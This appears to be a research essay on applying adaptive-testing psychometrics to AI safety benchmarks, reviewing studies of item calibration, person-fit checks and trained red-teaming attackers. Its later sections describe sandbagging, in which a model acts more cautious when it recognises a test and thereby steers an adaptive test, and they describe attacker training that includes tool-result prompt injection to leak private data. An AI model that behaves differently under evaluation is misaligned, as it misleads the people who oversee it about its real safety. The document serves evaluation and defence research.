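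Other checks use responses from the live test. In simulations, Glas found that three statistical tests for drift had moderate to good power to detect shifts in difficulty (*Quality control of online calibration in computerized assessment*). Researchers are still refining such checks, as in *IRT Residual-Based Approach to Detecting Item Parameter Drift in CAT* (2026).

It is less clear how much damage drift does. *The Impact of Item Parameter Drift in Computer Adaptive Testing (CAT)* reports negligible effects in simulations that varied the number of drifting items, the size of the drift and the size of the pool. Han and Guo (2011), in *Potential Impact of Item Parameter Drift Due to Practice and Curriculum Change*, object that most simulations have made drift too simple. Both positions fit the arithmetic. If four items in a 20-item Rasch test become half a logit easier, the ability estimate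 rises by about 0.1 logits, which is small compared with a standard error of about 0.45. If all 20 items do, the estimate rises by half a logit, and a longer test will not reduce that error.

The second pattern seems more likely for AI models. Developers train against whole families of attacks, so every item built on a role-play trick may become easier from one model to the next, while items built on other tricks stay equally difficult. The physics test also drifted topic by topic, but over ten years.

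AI testers, however, have a kind of anchor that exam boards lack, because they can rerun an open-weight model unchanged ten years later, which is impossible with a class of students. If the judge and the settings also stay the same, an item's difficulty for the old reference models cannot drift. The relative difficulty of items may still be different for new models, and rerunning the old models will not reveal this, so testers have to compare families of items on the new models.

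### Items that look better than they are

Calibration also contains ordinary errors. If chance makes an item's discrimination look higher than it is, the adaptive program overestimates how much information the item provides and picks it more often. Psychometricians call this capitalisation on chance. Rutherford and colleagues guarded against a similar error by running their agents a second time on the levels where the agents had done worst.

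Suppose every item in a bank of 100 truly has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty equal to the test-taker's ability, and the discrimination estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. A program that picks the 20 items with the highest estimates will get an average estimate of about 1.28. It will report a standard error of 0.35 for the person's ability, when the real one is 0.45. With a bank of 1,000 items, the 20 highest estimates will contain larger errors, and the program will report 0.30, although the real standard error is still 0.45.

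In 2000, van der Linden and Glas simulated adaptive tests with items from a Dutch test of English to study how calibration errors affect item selection. *Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Olea, Barrada and colleagues, 2012) summarises their findings. At every level of ability, the program favoured items calibrated on small samples, especially samples of 250 people, because small samples produce larger errors. It hardly ever selected items with below-average discrimination. Under some conditions, raising the ratio of bank size to test length made the ability estimates less accurate. Sympson-Hetter exposure control only partly solved the problem.

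Olea and colleagues then ran their own simulations, with banks of 197 and 788 items calibrated on 500 to 2,000 simulated people. Across broad ranges of ability, the adaptive test overstated its precision by up to 40%. The problem was worse when the bank was large relative to the test.

One remedy is to estimate the item parameters twice, on separate groups of people, and use one set to choose items and the other to score them. Van der Linden and Glas proposed a version of this in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*. Another remedy is to ignore discrimination and choose the item whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate. In a 2002 comparison that Olea and colleagues cite, this gave essentially unbiased estimates of information, but it makes ability estimates less precise than choosing items by information does.

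The conditions for this failure are worse in AI testing. SecProbe chooses tasks partly by discrimination, and its first estimates come from 12 agents, a twentieth of the sample size that already caused problems in the Dutch data. However, most of its task choices stayed the same under the Rasch model, so errors in the discrimination estimates may not have affected them much. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation avoids this error by using the Rasch model throughout.

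### A bad start

An able student who misreads the first question gets an easier one next. Most adaptive tests don't let the student go back, as Wainer notes, because the program has already chosen later questions based on that answer. Rulison and Loken (2009), in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, showed that when able students make early mistakes, even a 45-item test can considerably underestimate their ability. Early lucky guesses by weak students did much less harm.

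Recovery is slow because, under the Rasch formula, a failed item pulls the ability estimate down in proportion to p, the predicted chance of passing, while a passed item pulls it up in proportion to 1 − p. For an item three logits below a student's true ability, p is 0.95, so it takes about 20 passes on equally easy items to offset one failure. If the items have a discrimination of 2, as those a greedy program tends to use first do, it takes about 400. The estimate rises and the items get harder with it, but the test may end before the estimate recovers.

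Rulison and Loken reduced the bias by using a weaker starting assumption about ability and a four-parameter model, which assumes that even the most able person sometimes slips. If the model caps the chance of passing at 98% and the discrimination is 2, the pull of a failure on that item drops from 2.0 to about 0.2. They found this approach slightly better than starting the test with less discriminating items. Early slips still concern researchers, and *A Robust Parameter Estimation Method for Addressing Aberrant Responses* (2026) offers another way to score tests that contain them.

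The effect is limited because few able people start this badly. Someone whose ability is three logits above the first item's difficulty fails that item only one time in 20, and the scoring formula would penalise the same slip on a fixed test. *Guess Again* (2011) used data from a live testing programme to simulate runs of correct answers at different points in the exam, and rejected the common belief that the first questions matter most. That study looked at correct answers, however, and Rulison and Loken also found that lucky correct answers do little harm.

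Slips happen in tests of language models too, such as when a model cuts a reply short or the judge misreads a refusal. People testing AI can deal with this much more easily than exam boards can, because they can rerun the first item and the model has no memory of its first answer. Wang and colleagues also begin with five items spread across the difficulty range, so one bad answer has less influence on what comes next.

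The psychometric remedy, the four-parameter model, is less suitable for red teaming. It discounts an able student's mistake on an easy question, which an exam board can treat as noise. But if a generally safe AI model complies with an easy harmful request, that may be the most important result of the test. A tester can reasonably discount the failure when estimating ability, but should then repeat the request many times to learn whether the model fails once in 1,000 tries or every time.

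### Keeping the topics balanced

Exam boards do not let a program choose questions solely by how much information they give about a student's ability. An anatomy test built that way might give one student mostly questions about muscles and hardly any about digestion, because the muscle questions matched that student's level. Two students could then get the same score for knowing different subjects. Georgiadou and colleagues warn that selecting questions by information alone can unbalance the content at some ability levels and make a test unfair to some groups.

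Operational tests therefore fix the mix of topics in advance. Han and Huh, in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, treat content balancing as one of three standard parts of item selection, along with the selection criterion and exposure control. Meeting the topic quotas is difficult when a program picks items one at a time. Van der Linden (2005), in *Capitalization on item calibration error in computer adaptive testing*, explains that an algorithm choosing the whole test at once could satisfy them naturally but could not adapt to the answers. If a program doesn't apply the quotas until late in the test, the only items left on a required topic may be far too easy or too hard.

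One solution is to rotate through the topics in proportion to their quotas. Another is the shadow test. Before each question, the program assembles a complete test that includes every item already used and satisfies every rule. It gives the most informative unused item from that test, returns the rest to the pool and repeats the process after the answer. *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests* reports that this technique also controlled item exposure perfectly, with a negligible effect on the accuracy of the ability estimates. *Multistage Testing* (Hendrickson, 2007) describes a third solution, the multistage test, which adapts only between preassembled sets of questions, so experts can review each set before anyone takes it.

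Using quotas to balance a test reduces its precision only slightly. If quotas force ten items of a 50-item Rasch test to lie two logits from the frontier, the standard error rises from 0.28 to 0.30.

Safety testers could use the same approach for categories of harm, with a minimum number of items for each. Otherwise, if most of the fraud requests in an item bank lie near a model's frontier and the weapons requests do not, the test will mostly measure how the model handles fraud. Quotas would also give separate results for each category, which might reveal a change confined to one, like the selective caution that barely showed in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' overall ability estimates.

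Quotas cover only the categories that somebody thought to list. Within each category, the program still aims at the frontier, so a balanced test may contain no easy requests. To cover those, testers would have to add quotas for difficulty. Exam boards have little reason to do this, because they want to know how able a student is and seldom how often the student gets easy questions wrong.

### Whether fresh items solve the exposure problem

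In 2000, Wainer hoped that automatic item generation would relieve the pressure on item pools, at least in subjects such as spelling and arithmetic. The systems that now write safety tests largely achieve this. If every model gets new items, memorising old ones doesn't help, and any two tests share almost no items.

A new item can still be familiar if it follows the same rules as an earlier one. Psychologists who write items from templates distinguish the rules that make an item hard from surface details that can vary freely, and they call items with the same rules clones. Glas and van der Linden, in *Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning*, wanted clones in order to enlarge item pools cheaply, and had to allow for differences in difficulty among clones. *Differential Effects of Social and Digital Feedback Interventions* uses clones for practice instead. A person who fails a puzzle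 about changing shapes gets help with a parallel puzzle, which has the same rules but looks different. Clones suit this purpose because practice on one can carry over to the next.

Attack generators also work from templates. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation can generate an enormous number of different harmful requests, but it builds them all from 397 skills. If each item used three skills drawn at random, a log of 500 items would include about 98% of the skills but only about 0.005% of the possible sets of three. A generator without explicit templates may repeat itself even more, as Perez and colleagues' attacker did with the word "invisible".

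Familiarity matters most when developers train a model on a generator's output and then test it with the same generator. The model may learn the generator's tactics, which would make all of that generator's items easier at once. This is not cheating in the way that memorising the GRE was. Early advocates of adaptive testing argued that a student who learned every item in a large pool had earned the score, like one who learned the whole dictionary before a spelling test. Similarly, a model that has learned to resist all 397 skills is safer against those skills. But its new score doesn't measure resistance to attacks in general, because attackers can use skills that aren't on the list.

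Exposure control could therefore apply to tactics as well as items. In 1993, researchers extended the Sympson-Hetter method to tests in which several questions share a text or other material, with separate limits for the material and the questions. A red-teaming system could likewise limit how often each skill appears. It could also reserve some skills for a final test and keep them out of every item that developers see or train on. If a model passed both sets of items equally often before training but does much better on the familiar ones afterward, the difference estimates how much of its improvement depends on knowing the generator.

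## What response data from language models show

Exam boards discovered the weaknesses of adaptive testing over decades. The fullest comparable evidence for language models comes from two studies published in 2026. Both collected many models' responses to thousands of safety items, fitted the two-parameter model to those responses, and checked how well a short adaptive test could reproduce the result of running every item.

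### The two data sets

In June, Spagliardi and colleagues analysed six benchmarks, each with responses from 29 to 82 models. They took four data sets from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by a Stanford research centre, and collected the other two, both multiple-choice tests, in one day for about $100. In each trial they set aside ten models, calibrated the items on the rest, and compared the adaptive test's ranking of the ten with the full benchmark's ranking. They measured agreement as a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, and averaged it over 70 to 100 random choices of the ten.

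The August study, by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, covered up to 192 models and eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. Five of the benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests. The other three test over-refusal, truthfulness, and the handling of health requests that may be harmful in context. Before fitting, the researchers dropped 188 items that had no usable responses or on which every model got the same result. The dropped items would include any attack that worked on every model. The researchers calibrated on three-quarters of the models and tested on the rest, mainly measuring the error in a model's predicted full score.

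### More than one kind of safety

Difficulty targeting places each model at one point on a scale, which makes sense only if the items measure one ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations between scores. They applied it to the abilities of 134 models on the eight benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three 77%.

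The three factors were named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests on HarmBench also did well on SORRY-Bench, with a correlation of 0.89. The same models tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which measures over-refusal and had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with the other two benchmarks. Truthfulness had almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01), while contextual harm was moderately correlated with it (0.65). The evidence that there is more than one factor is stronger than the evidence that there are exactly three, because a two-factor model did better on one of the statistical criteria.

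A strict model might have an ability of 2 at refusing harmful requests and −2 at answering harmless ones. A program that averages these to 0 would choose items with a difficulty of 0, and the model would pass 88% of the harmful requests and 12% of the harmless ones. Neither kind is near the frontier, so each item would provide 0.105 units of information, while an item matched to the model's ability on that behaviour would provide 0.25. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation avoids this problem by keeping a separate scale for each behaviour.

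Averaging opposed benchmarks also produces a score that is hard to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 25 adaptively chosen items to estimate how models rank on the plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, and the estimated ranking had a correlation of only 0.79 with the actual one. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that all three benchmarks rewarded strictness, the correlation rose to 0.96. But the average then measures something else, and a model that refused everything would rank first.

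A single benchmark can mix abilities too. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined the responses of 81 language models on HELM Safety to HarmBench, which includes direct harmful requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers withheld a fifth of the responses and predicted them from the rest. The best statistical model with one ability gave the actual outcome a typical probability of 72%, and one with a separate ability for each type of request gave it 77%. Copyright requests stood out most, probably because reproducing a protected text depends mainly on whether the language model has memorised it. Separating direct from embedded requests still improved the predictions slightly after the researchers removed the copyright requests.

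Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall ability. On 13 of the 398 items, one developer's models passed clearly more often than the other's. When they estimated a separate ability for each type of request, only one such item remained. Separate abilities can absorb real differences between the developers, though, so some of the 13 may still reflect such differences. Either way, a single difficulty for each of those items would be wrong for at least one developer's models, and a program that relied on it would misjudge how close the items were to those models' frontier.

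### Adaptive against random selection

Both studies found that adaptive tests can be very short. For each benchmark, this table shows how many items the adaptive test of Spagliardi and colleagues needed to reach an agreement of 0.90, and the agreement of a random sample of the same size. The adaptive test never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so the SafetyBench figures are for the largest test they tried.

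| Benchmark | Items in full | Items used | Adaptive agreement | Random agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Adaptive selection uses between 80% (SimpleSafetyTests) and 99.9% (AIR-Bench) fewer items than the full benchmark. This range excludes HarmBench, where random selection did equally well, and SafetyBench. The reduction is much smaller when compared with a random sample. On AIR-Bench, 38 random items gave an agreement of 0.93, so a tester who skipped calibration would have needed only about 30 more items per model.

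Adaptive testing failed most clearly on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test covering seven categories of safety. Random samples reached 0.90 after about 556 items, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 after more than 3,000. The program's choice of items must have caused the gap, because random items scored with the adaptive test's formula also reached 0.97.

Spagliardi and colleagues do not explain the result, but small calibration samples probably contributed. After they set aside ten of the 29 models, only 19 were left to calibrate 11,435 items, which must have made many items look more discriminating than they were. This can't be the whole explanation, because adaptive selection did slightly better than random selection on the biology test, which had equally few models. The most discriminating items may also have come from only a few of SafetyBench's seven categories, whereas a random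 sample represents each category roughly in proportion to its size.

Spreading the items over the difficulty range improved agreement on SafetyBench and changed it little on the other five benchmarks. Spagliardi and colleagues built one of their fixed subsets from the items that most reduced uncertainty about the models' abilities, and its agreement on SafetyBench was also 0.82. When they sorted the items into four bands of difficulty and took turns picking from each, agreement rose to 0.91. On the other five benchmarks, at the sizes in the table, the same change moved agreement by between −0.06 and +0.02.

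Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the advantage of adaptive selection over random selection shrank as tests got longer. With ten items, adaptive selection predicted full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error. With 25 items, the reduction was 4% to 21%. With 50 items, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. The advantage lasted longer for a combined score over all eight. Random selection needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones, and the two methods became hard to distinguish beyond 100 items.

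Spagliardi and colleagues saw a similar convergence on AIR-Bench and attributed it to a shortage of highly discriminating items. An adaptive test uses these up early, and a growing random sample eventually includes many of them.

Random selection also does well outside safety. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, compared ways of shortening 70 benchmarks. On 44 text benchmarks, random subsets had an average error of 3.47 percentage points, compared with 3.65 for tinyBenchmarks, a method based on item response theory. However, random subsets occasionally produce a large error. Language models tend to fail the same items, so a subset that happens to be easy raises every model's score, and testing more models does not average the error away. Such an error matters more for a failure rate than for a ranking, since a shift shared by all models leaves their order unchanged.

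Ling and colleagues reduce the risk by drawing many random subsets and running a few cheap models on a larger pool of items. They keep the subset on which those models' average scores are closest to their averages on the pool. This lowered the error on text benchmarks to 2.92 points. The method also suits someone looking for failures, because it does not favour the frontier.

Difficulty targeting is therefore most useful when each test is slow or expensive. SecProbe's agents can spend two hours on a task, so skipping 41 of the 181 tasks is worthwhile. When a test is a single prompt that costs a fraction of a cent, a few hundred randomly chosen items usually rank models about as well as targeted ones, and also give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate on the benchmark.

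### Discrimination that does not repeat

Adaptive selection depends on the discrimination estimates, which can be very unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their models into two halves and fitted each half separately. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked them in the second. On average, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench.

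The cause is partly mathematical. If every model above a certain ability passes an item and every model below it fails, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step, and the estimate of discrimination grows without limit. With few models, a perfect split like this can easily happen by chance.

The remedy is regularisation, which here means adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values. With it, the top items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. Because information depends on the square of discrimination, an item that keeps 68% provides only about 46% of the expected information, and one that keeps 28% provides about 8%. The full data set has twice as many models as each half, so its estimates should be steadier than these figures suggest, but the loss of discrimination is still the capitalisation on chance that psychometricians found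 in exams.

Stewart and colleagues found that estimating discrimination can make predictions worse. With a single ability, the Rasch model gave the withheld responses a typical probability of 72%, compared with 63% for the two-parameter model. With a separate ability for each type of request, the two-parameter model predicted slightly better. Wang and colleagues had also found that the Rasch model predicted better, but they used only nine reference models. A larger sample of 81 was not enough by itself to reverse that result.

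The extent of these problems is still unclear. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran simulations under 18,000 conditions modelled on real benchmarks. Classical fitting methods could become too slow for large benchmarks, and faster methods could produce unreliable rankings and item estimates when the set of models was small or had an unusual spread of abilities. However, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports strong agreement between two halves of its set of models on mathematics and general knowledge benchmarks, at least when both halves answered in the same language.

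Even perfectly stable estimates would apply only to the models whose responses were used to produce them. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that an item's difficulty and discrimination are specific to the models studied. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expect future models to need a new calibration.

### Catching a model that behaves differently under test

The same response data can reveal a model whose behaviour does not fit its score. AI testers worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs differently when it recognises a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imitated one form of sandbagging with their hidden instructions, which told the models that they were being evaluated and should be cautious.

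They looked for the change with a person-fit statistic, which psychologists use to find cheating and careless answers in exams. It measures how improbable a whole pattern of responses is for someone of the estimated ability:

person-fit = (log-probability of the responses − its expected value) / its standard deviation

A student who solves the hardest problems but misses easy ones gets a very low value, even if their total score is ordinary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran 196 direct requests from HarmBench and set the threshold to flag 10% of 171 ordinary models.

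| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category of harm | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| On every item | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Caution on every item is harder to detect because it looks like the ordinary behaviour of a safer model. But it raises the ability estimate by a median of 1.69 logits and by as much as 3.94, so a second test compared the model's ability on 40 items with an earlier estimate. This test caught 84% of these runs. The two tests together caught between 94% and 97% of the runs, depending on where the model was cautious.

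These are good results for failures that barely change the ability estimate. But if ten models in 1,000 were sandbagging selectively, the person-fit test would flag nine or ten of them along with about 99 that were not sandbagging. The second test requires an estimate from when the model behaved normally, which a newly released model does not have. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also note that models following a hidden instruction may be easier to catch than models trained to vary their behaviour.

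### Why person-fit needs items away from the frontier

A response is surprising only if another response was more likely. At the frontier, a pass and a failure are equally likely, so neither is surprising. *Computer-Adaptive Testing*, a note on a website about Rasch measurement, points out that aiming for 50% success removes the basis for the usual analysis of fit.

Under the Rasch model, the variance of a response's log-probability is the squared distance from the frontier times p(1 − p). The size of the effect follows from this variance, which person-fit statistics rely on to detect unexpected response patterns.

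| Distance from the frontier (logits) | Information about ability | Variance for person-fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

Items two or three logits from the frontier give the best chance of detecting odd patterns, but an adaptive test rarely selects them once its ability estimate has settled.

Armstrong, Stoumbos and colleagues (2007), in *On the Performance of the lZ Person-Fit Statistic*, showed how much the range of item difficulties matters in simulated exams of 121 items. They took test-takers with an ability of −2.5 and changed their answers on 18 random items to correct, as if they had seen those items in advance. When item difficulties ran from −2.7 to 2.7, the statistic caught 88% of the cases. When all the items lay between −2.7 and −2.0, close to the test-takers' ability, it caught 1.5%, less than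 the 3.1% of honest test-takers it flagged by mistake.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the same statistic, but on a fixed set of items that included both easy and hard ones. On a subsample of 100 items, it also flagged all 11 runs with caution in one category under the simplest instruction. These detection rates may not hold for a test made only of frontier items.

Psychologists have developed other statistics for adaptive tests. *Exploring new methods to detect person misfit in CAT* (Meijer and van Krimpen-Stoop, 2006) notes that the standard statistics do not follow their usual distributions in adaptive tests, so the usual thresholds do not apply. One alternative keeps a running total of how far each response exceeds the expected one, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and flags misfit if the total passes a limit. A second total does the same for responses that fall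 short. *CUSUM-based person-fit statistics for adaptive testing* (van Krimpen-Stoop, 2001) found that such totals detected misfit better than other statistics. The totals build up over runs of unexpected passes or failures, so they could miss a trigger that appears only occasionally.

### How a cautious model could steer an adaptive test

An adaptive test uses a model's responses to choose the next items, so a model that changes its behaviour also changes the test. Van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer (2000) made this point about people in *Detection of Person Misfit in Computerized Adaptive Tests with Polytomous Items*. If a person's responses do not fit the statistical model, both the ability estimate and the test that the program builds from it may be wrong. Extending this to AI models is an inference from the formulas, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not report which items an adaptive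 program would have chosen for their cautious models.

Suppose a model has an ability of 0 in ordinary use, and extra caution under test raises it by the median of 1.69 logits. If every item has a discrimination of 1, the program will settle on items with a difficulty of about 1.69. The model passes half of these under test but would pass only 16% in ordinary use. The program hardly ever runs items with a difficulty near 0, which the model would pass about half the time in ordinary use. The pass rate under test still looks normal because it stays near the program's target of one half.

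The error also affects easy requests. For a request with a difficulty of −3, the formula predicts a failure rate of 0.9% from the inflated ability estimate, but the true rate in ordinary use is 4.7%. Over a million such requests, there would be about 47,000 failures instead of the 9,000 or so the developer would expect.

A fixed benchmark would record the same cautious responses, so it would also overestimate safety. But it would use the same items each time, so the developer could compare each response with the one from an earlier run or with the deployed model's response to the same request. Two adaptive tests taken at abilities of 0 and 1.69 would share few items, so the developer would mainly have to compare the ability estimates.

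In a test of dangerous capability, a model that deliberately failed would get easier tasks after each failure, and the program would stop offering the hard tasks on which the model might have shown its real skill. Testers could limit this by also giving every model a fixed set of items across the whole range of difficulty. A person-fit test would then have suitable items, and the model could not influence which of these items it received.

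### Equal abilities and different failures

All these agreement figures measure how well a short test reproduces a longer one, not whether the longer test covers the failures that matter. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say this about their own short tests, and add that reproducing a benchmark does not show that it predicts safety in deployment.

Their data also show that a correct ability estimate can miss large differences between models. They compared all 8,911 pairs of models in their group of 134, and a 40-item test could distinguish all but 41 pairs on at least one benchmark. The models in those 41 pairs had matching abilities on all eight benchmarks, yet they differed on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total.

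Some of these differences are noise, because a model's results can change from one run to the next. When the researchers reran the models, a median of 2.8% of results changed on Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of harmful requests, and 25% changed on TruthfulQA, where small changes in wording can affect the score. If the other six benchmarks were as consistent as Do-Not-Answer, noise would explain roughly 320 of the 1,052 differences. The rest would be requests that only one of the two models handles acceptably. A developer choosing between the models would learn nothing about these requests from the ability estimates.

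A failure that would be serious for a user can also get little weight in a model's ability estimate, if it occurs on an item that does not separate strong models from weak ones. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if the items they fail differ in how well they make this separation, a property called discrimination.

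High agreement can also hide the fact that a benchmark now finds few failures. Stewart and colleagues considered four HELM Safety data sets that might measure the refusal of harmful requests, and found that models passed between 92% and 94% of the items on three of them. On one of these, Anthropic Red Team, Spagliardi and colleagues could still separate the safest models. A model that responded safely to 95.7% of the items was nearly five logits from one that did so for 99.9%. In the full results, the first model failed about 43 items and the second failed one. An adaptive test can recover the order of the two models from about 50 items, but it won't identify most of the 43 failures that the developer would need to fix.

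Both studies used single prompts and replies, so even perfect agreement would be no evidence about failures in long conversations or in tasks with tools. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest spending the money saved by short tests on a wider range of benchmarks. Correlation with existing benchmarks is a poor basis for choosing them. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank models in nearly the same order, so someone who wants only a ranking could drop one, but the dropped benchmark might contain the only request that exposes a particular failure.

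## Experiments with trained red-teaming models

Trained attackers can find some failures that sets of single prompts miss, because they can hold a conversation with the target or plant text in a file that it will read. They don't need calibrated items or a difficulty scale. A widely used training method still makes an attacker learn most from goals on which about half of its attempts succeed, even though the reward does not favour that success rate.

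### Learning from mixed results

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, describe AdvGRPO, a Microsoft system that trains attackers with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The attacker makes several attempts at the same goal, eight in the single-message version. The program then compares each attempt's reward with those of the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

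Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely, while eight equal rewards make every advantage zero. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the formula gives these values:

| Successful attacks out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each resisted attack | Total size of the advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
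| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The total is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), the square root of the learnability score from the maze experiments. Like that score, it peaks at the frontier, but it falls more slowly on either side. When only one attack in a group of eight succeeds, training strongly reinforces it, which helps an attacker that has only just found a weakness. But this requires a success in the group, and if an attack works once in 1,000 tries, 99.2% of groups of eight will contain none.

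Each update also makes success more likely, so the attacker moves past the frontier towards prompts that are harder for the target. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation would stop rewarding it there. A GRPO attacker keeps its high reward but stops learning from the goal, and it gains no extra reward for finding a second way to achieve it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues use graded rewards to get more out of failed attempts. Their judge marks the target's reply from 0 to 10 on how well it serves the harmful goal, how harmful its content is and how much detail it gives:

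reward = goal × (harm + detail) / 200

A vague reply with marks of 8, 1 and 3 gets a reward of 0.16, and a somewhat fuller one with marks of 8, 2 and 6 gets 0.32. Eight flat refusals would still all get about the same reward, near zero, so a second reward scores the attacker's messages for coherence and for sticking to the goal and the assigned strategy. This lets the attacker improve before its first successful attack, but a high score on the second reward is not evidence that the target has a weakness.

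The training worked well against GPT-4.1. With up to five messages, an attacker built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model succeeded on 91% of HarmBench goals, up from 60% before training. A smaller reasoning model, limited to one message, went from 0.5% to 71%. Models that had only had their safety training removed did much worse, with the best reaching 55%, so being willing to attack does not by itself make a model an effective attacker.

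When the attacker and defender train together, a lack of mixed results can also hold back the defender. If neither has had preliminary training, the defender soon dominates because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones, and its rewards then barely vary. When the attacker had no preliminary training, 32% of attacks from the WildJailbreak benchmark succeeded against the final defender, compared with 22% under the full method. The results varied so much across three runs that chance could explain this gap.

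### Settling on one kind of success

The AdvGRPO attacker ended up using the same kind of fictional framing for nearly every goal. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewarding less predictable word choice. The surface details became more varied, but the attacks still took similar approaches, and their success rate fell from 84% to 73%. A second method, which rebalances the training updates to keep word choice from narrowing, changed neither diversity nor success rate.

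They conclude that the reward itself causes the collapse, because it favours attacks that work reliably and does not encourage alternatives. An attacker can therefore reach a 90% success rate by finding the same weakness hundreds of times. The narrow range of attacks may also explain why the defender remained weak against other attacks. After training against the stronger attacker, it still gave in to 24% of a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online, down from 39%. On HarmBench, its failure rate fell from 19% to 5%.

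Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found a similar collapse in *Active Attacks*, in attackers designed to avoid it. They started with GFlowNets, which train an attacker to produce prompts in proportion to their reward, so that every kind of success should appear. In practice, the attacker kept returning to the easiest successes to find and rarely explored areas where rewards were scarce. All three sample prompts they print from one such attacker are versions of the same privacy violation.

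Their remedy is to take the reward away from whatever the attacker has already found:

1. The attacker trains for a fixed number of steps, and the program saves every prompt that draws a harmful reply.
2. The program trains the target to refuse the saved prompts.
3. It resets the attacker to its original weights and clears its record of past attempts, so that it does not keep trying what used to work.
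4. The attacker starts again on the hardened target, and the new prompts join the earlier ones in a single collection.

The easy successes disappear first, which forces the attacker on to harder ones. This added only 6% to the computing cost.

Yun and colleagues trained a defended model on each method's prompts, then tested each attacker against the model trained on the other's prompts. The ordinary GFlowNet attacker succeeded 0.07% of the time, while the Active Attacks version succeeded 31.28% of the time. The version of *Active Attacks* presented at ICML in 2026 describes this as a relative gain of more than 400 times. That ratio is very sensitive to small changes in the lower rate, and would halve if the GFlowNet attacker had succeeded 0.14% of the time. The 31.28% rate is more informative because it means that a model trained to refuse the GFlowNet attacker's prompts still failed on almost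 a third of the prompts from Active Attacks.

Across four small targets and all the attack methods in the study, models defended with GFlowNet prompts resisted 91.0% of attacks on average, and those defended with Active Attacks prompts resisted 99.7%.

Retraining the target moves the frontier to requests that the attacker would otherwise have ignored, but it also changes the model being tested. An attack that works on the hardened copy might not work on the original, so anyone reporting on a deployed model should rerun the attack on that model. Rare failures remain hard to find in every round because the reward depends on how harmful the target's replies are on average. A request that draws a harmful reply once in 1,000 tries receives almost no reward.

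### Many opponents for GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red produces varied attacks because it trains against many targets at once. When Wallace and colleagues used a single target in early trials, attackers often converged on a narrow class of attacks. When several targets resist different attacks, no single attack beats them all, so the attacker has to probe each one for its weaknesses. An early version trained against nine fixed targets learned to do this, and attacks it wrote for one target did not always work on the other eight.

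Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker from GPT-5.5, with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. In each exercise, the attacker receives a scenario, such as an agent reading email, and a goal, such as leaking simulated private data. It can alter one tool result or a few unprivileged files.

An attacker that keeps adapting to stronger targets might forget how to beat older ones. To check this, the researchers tested saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the target on one type of task. Later attackers were almost always better against every version of the target, including the earliest. Attackers trained against a fixed target were good mainly at beating that target.

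This is good evidence that the attacker did not lose strength, but weaker evidence that it kept its full range of attacks. Wallace and colleagues observed that simple classes of attack appeared early in training and more complex ones later. A late attacker could therefore beat an early target with a powerful new attack even if it no longer produced the simple ones. A developer who wants to know whether an old weakness has returned still has to save the old attacks and rerun them.

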